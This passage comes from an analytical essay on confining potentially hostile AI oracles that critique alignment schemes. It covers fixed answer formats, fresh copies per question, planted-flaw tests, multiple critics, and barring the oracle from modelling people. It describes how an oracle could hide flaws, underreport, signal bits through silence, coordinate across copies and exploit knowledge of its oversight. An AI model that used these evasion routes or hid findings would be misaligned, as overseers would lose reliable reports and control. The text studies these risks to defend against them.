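One reader of Fischer's post worried that if people scrap every oracle that refuses to answer, the scrapped ones might all be part of a long-term plan in which a later oracle escapes and rewards the rest. Fischer thought this would take a kind of perfect coordination, because each oracle would have to predict which questions people could answer with help from the others. If finding flaws takes only limited understanding, a useful critic probably could not coordinate this way. If it takes the understanding needed to design a sound scheme, people would have to rely more on confinement and on the oracle's goals.

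### Restrictions and what they cost

**Fixed answer formats.** Christiano (*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, 2010) showed how to get a mathematical proof from AIs that may be hostile without letting them choose which proof. People ask one AI whether it can find a proof one digit long, a new AI whether it can find one two digits long, and so on. When an AI finds a proof, people ask further AIs whether any proof of that length starts with 0, then with 00 or 01, until they have every digit. Each AI has to submit its proof to an automatic filter, which tells people only "yes" or "no".

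People end up with the shortest proof the AIs could find, or the alphabetically first if several are equally short. An AI can't fake a "yes", because the filter would reject an invalid proof. It can still pretend to have found nothing, so the method relies on giving it a reason to succeed.

The engineers could similarly ask for the shortest counterexample instead of whichever one the oracle selects. This would make it harder for the oracle to steer them through its choice of true objections or to hide a message in its wording. But they would need a filter that recognises a counterexample automatically, and most alignment schemes have none. The shortest counterexample might also be trivial, and it would come without an explanation. The method is also slow, since a proof ten million digits long would take at least 20 million questions.

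Fischer proposes a looser limit for cases with many acceptable answers, of which only a few are dangerous. If ten of a million acceptable answers were dangerous, people could add an arbitrary requirement that only one answer in 100,000 meets. About ten acceptable answers would remain, with about a 0.01% chance that any of them was dangerous.

For a critic, the acceptable answers might be all the ways of describing true flaws. The arbitrary requirement would then make it hard for the oracle to choose wording that manipulates the reader. Applying the requirement to the flaws themselves would be a mistake, because if a scheme had only one serious flaw, the requirement would almost certainly exclude it.

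Whatever the format, the oracle can still choose between reporting a flaw and staying silent. That choice lets it send one bit per question, or a kilobyte over about 8,000 questions. A reader of Fischer's post thought an AI might be able to conquer the world with a kilobyte.

If people start a new copy of the oracle for each question, no copy can remember earlier answers or slowly win people's trust. But the copies still have the same training and probably the same aims, so they may make the same choices without communicating. The schemes can also carry information from one copy to the next. If the fifth draft of a scheme contains three unusual safeguards, a new copy can guess what earlier copies objected to.

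Making the critic start from nothing each time limits it most on schemes that have been through many rounds of review. It may need to study such a scheme for weeks to find what others have missed, and a new copy can't build on earlier work. People could give it notes from previous reviews, but the copies could then influence each other through the notes.

Developers can plant known flaws in schemes and count how many the oracle reports. Carlsmith suggests a related test for methods that help people judge research. Researchers would write subtly bad philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot the mistakes, and see whether those people do better with AI help. Such tests take some of the oracle's time, and developers have to remove the planted flaws afterward.

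Tests with planted flaws are better at exposing an oracle that misses many flaws than one that hides a few. Suppose an oracle can find 90% of flaws but hides 5% of those it finds. It would report about 51 of 60 planted flaws instead of 54, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it hid only one kind of flaw, and nobody had planted that kind, its score wouldn't change.

**Independent critics.** Barstad also points out that people can give the same request to many different AI systems. An oracle can then hide a flaw in a scheme only if all the other systems fail to report it, which is more likely if they share blind spots and more likely still if they cooperate with the oracle.

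More critics also mean more false objections. If each of five critics wrongly objects to 10% of sound schemes, independently of the others, about 41% of sound schemes will receive at least one false objection. People have to investigate every objection, because if they drop any scheme that receives one, each critic can veto any scheme. Adding critics therefore makes it harder for a critic to steer people by staying silent, but easier to steer them with false objections unless they check every one.

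Withholding details of the oracle's own oversight makes it harder for the oracle to apply what it knows about weak oversight to its own situation, and sacrifices almost no useful criticism. In the backup example, the oracle needs to know what the raters of the maintenance model see, but not who reviews its own answers or how. Carlsmith similarly doubts that alignment research requires an AI to know much about its circumstances.

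The risk is greater if the company uses the same methods to check all its models, since the oracle can then guess how people check it. The company could use different methods for the oracle, but it could never have the oracle criticize them. It would have to ask people or another critic to look for weaknesses in how it oversees the oracle, its best critic.

**Barring the oracle from modelling some subjects.** The most drastic restriction would keep the oracle from thinking about certain subjects. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that may model minds only in a few approved, limited ways. The name refers to behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner, from a time when scientists considered it disreputable to discuss what goes on inside people's heads. Such an AI might still understand material objects and technology very well, but it would be much less able to deceive or manipulate its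 programmers. It would also find it harder to improve itself, because it couldn't model its own mind in detail.

Yudkowsky wrote in *Epistemic exclusion* (2015) that nobody had investigated how to make an AI leave out part of reality in a lasting way. This is difficult because most facts are connected to many others. He imagines an AI that is good at predicting everything except the contents of your basement. To predict the rest of the world well, it would probably build something that wasn't technically a model of the basement but did the same job.

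An oracle that had to predict scores without modelling raters might do the same by learning that reports containing the word "succeeded" earn more points if the file list looks complete, which is in effect a model of the raters. Yudkowsky adds that an imperfect exclusion might be good enough for most practical purposes. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* is more sceptical. It considers a proposal to stop an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences that might influence it, and argues that making the AI resistant to their influence would be more practical.

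Being unable to model people would severely limit a critic of alignment schemes. It would miss the flaw in the backup scheme, which fails because of what raters believe when they see a list of files, though it might still find a bug in the program that copies the database. Arbital acknowledges that the restriction would rule out some obvious ways to make progress on getting an AI to learn what people value. A commenter on the page doubts that developers would accept such a large loss of usefulness, and adds that if an AI is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something deeper is probably wrong with it.

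Developers would also have to change how they train models, because today's models learn from text full of human psychology. As a compromise, the engineers could give a restricted oracle a table of past reports and their scores. The oracle could then detect that honest reports of failed jobs score badly, but only if someone had thought to include such reports in the table.
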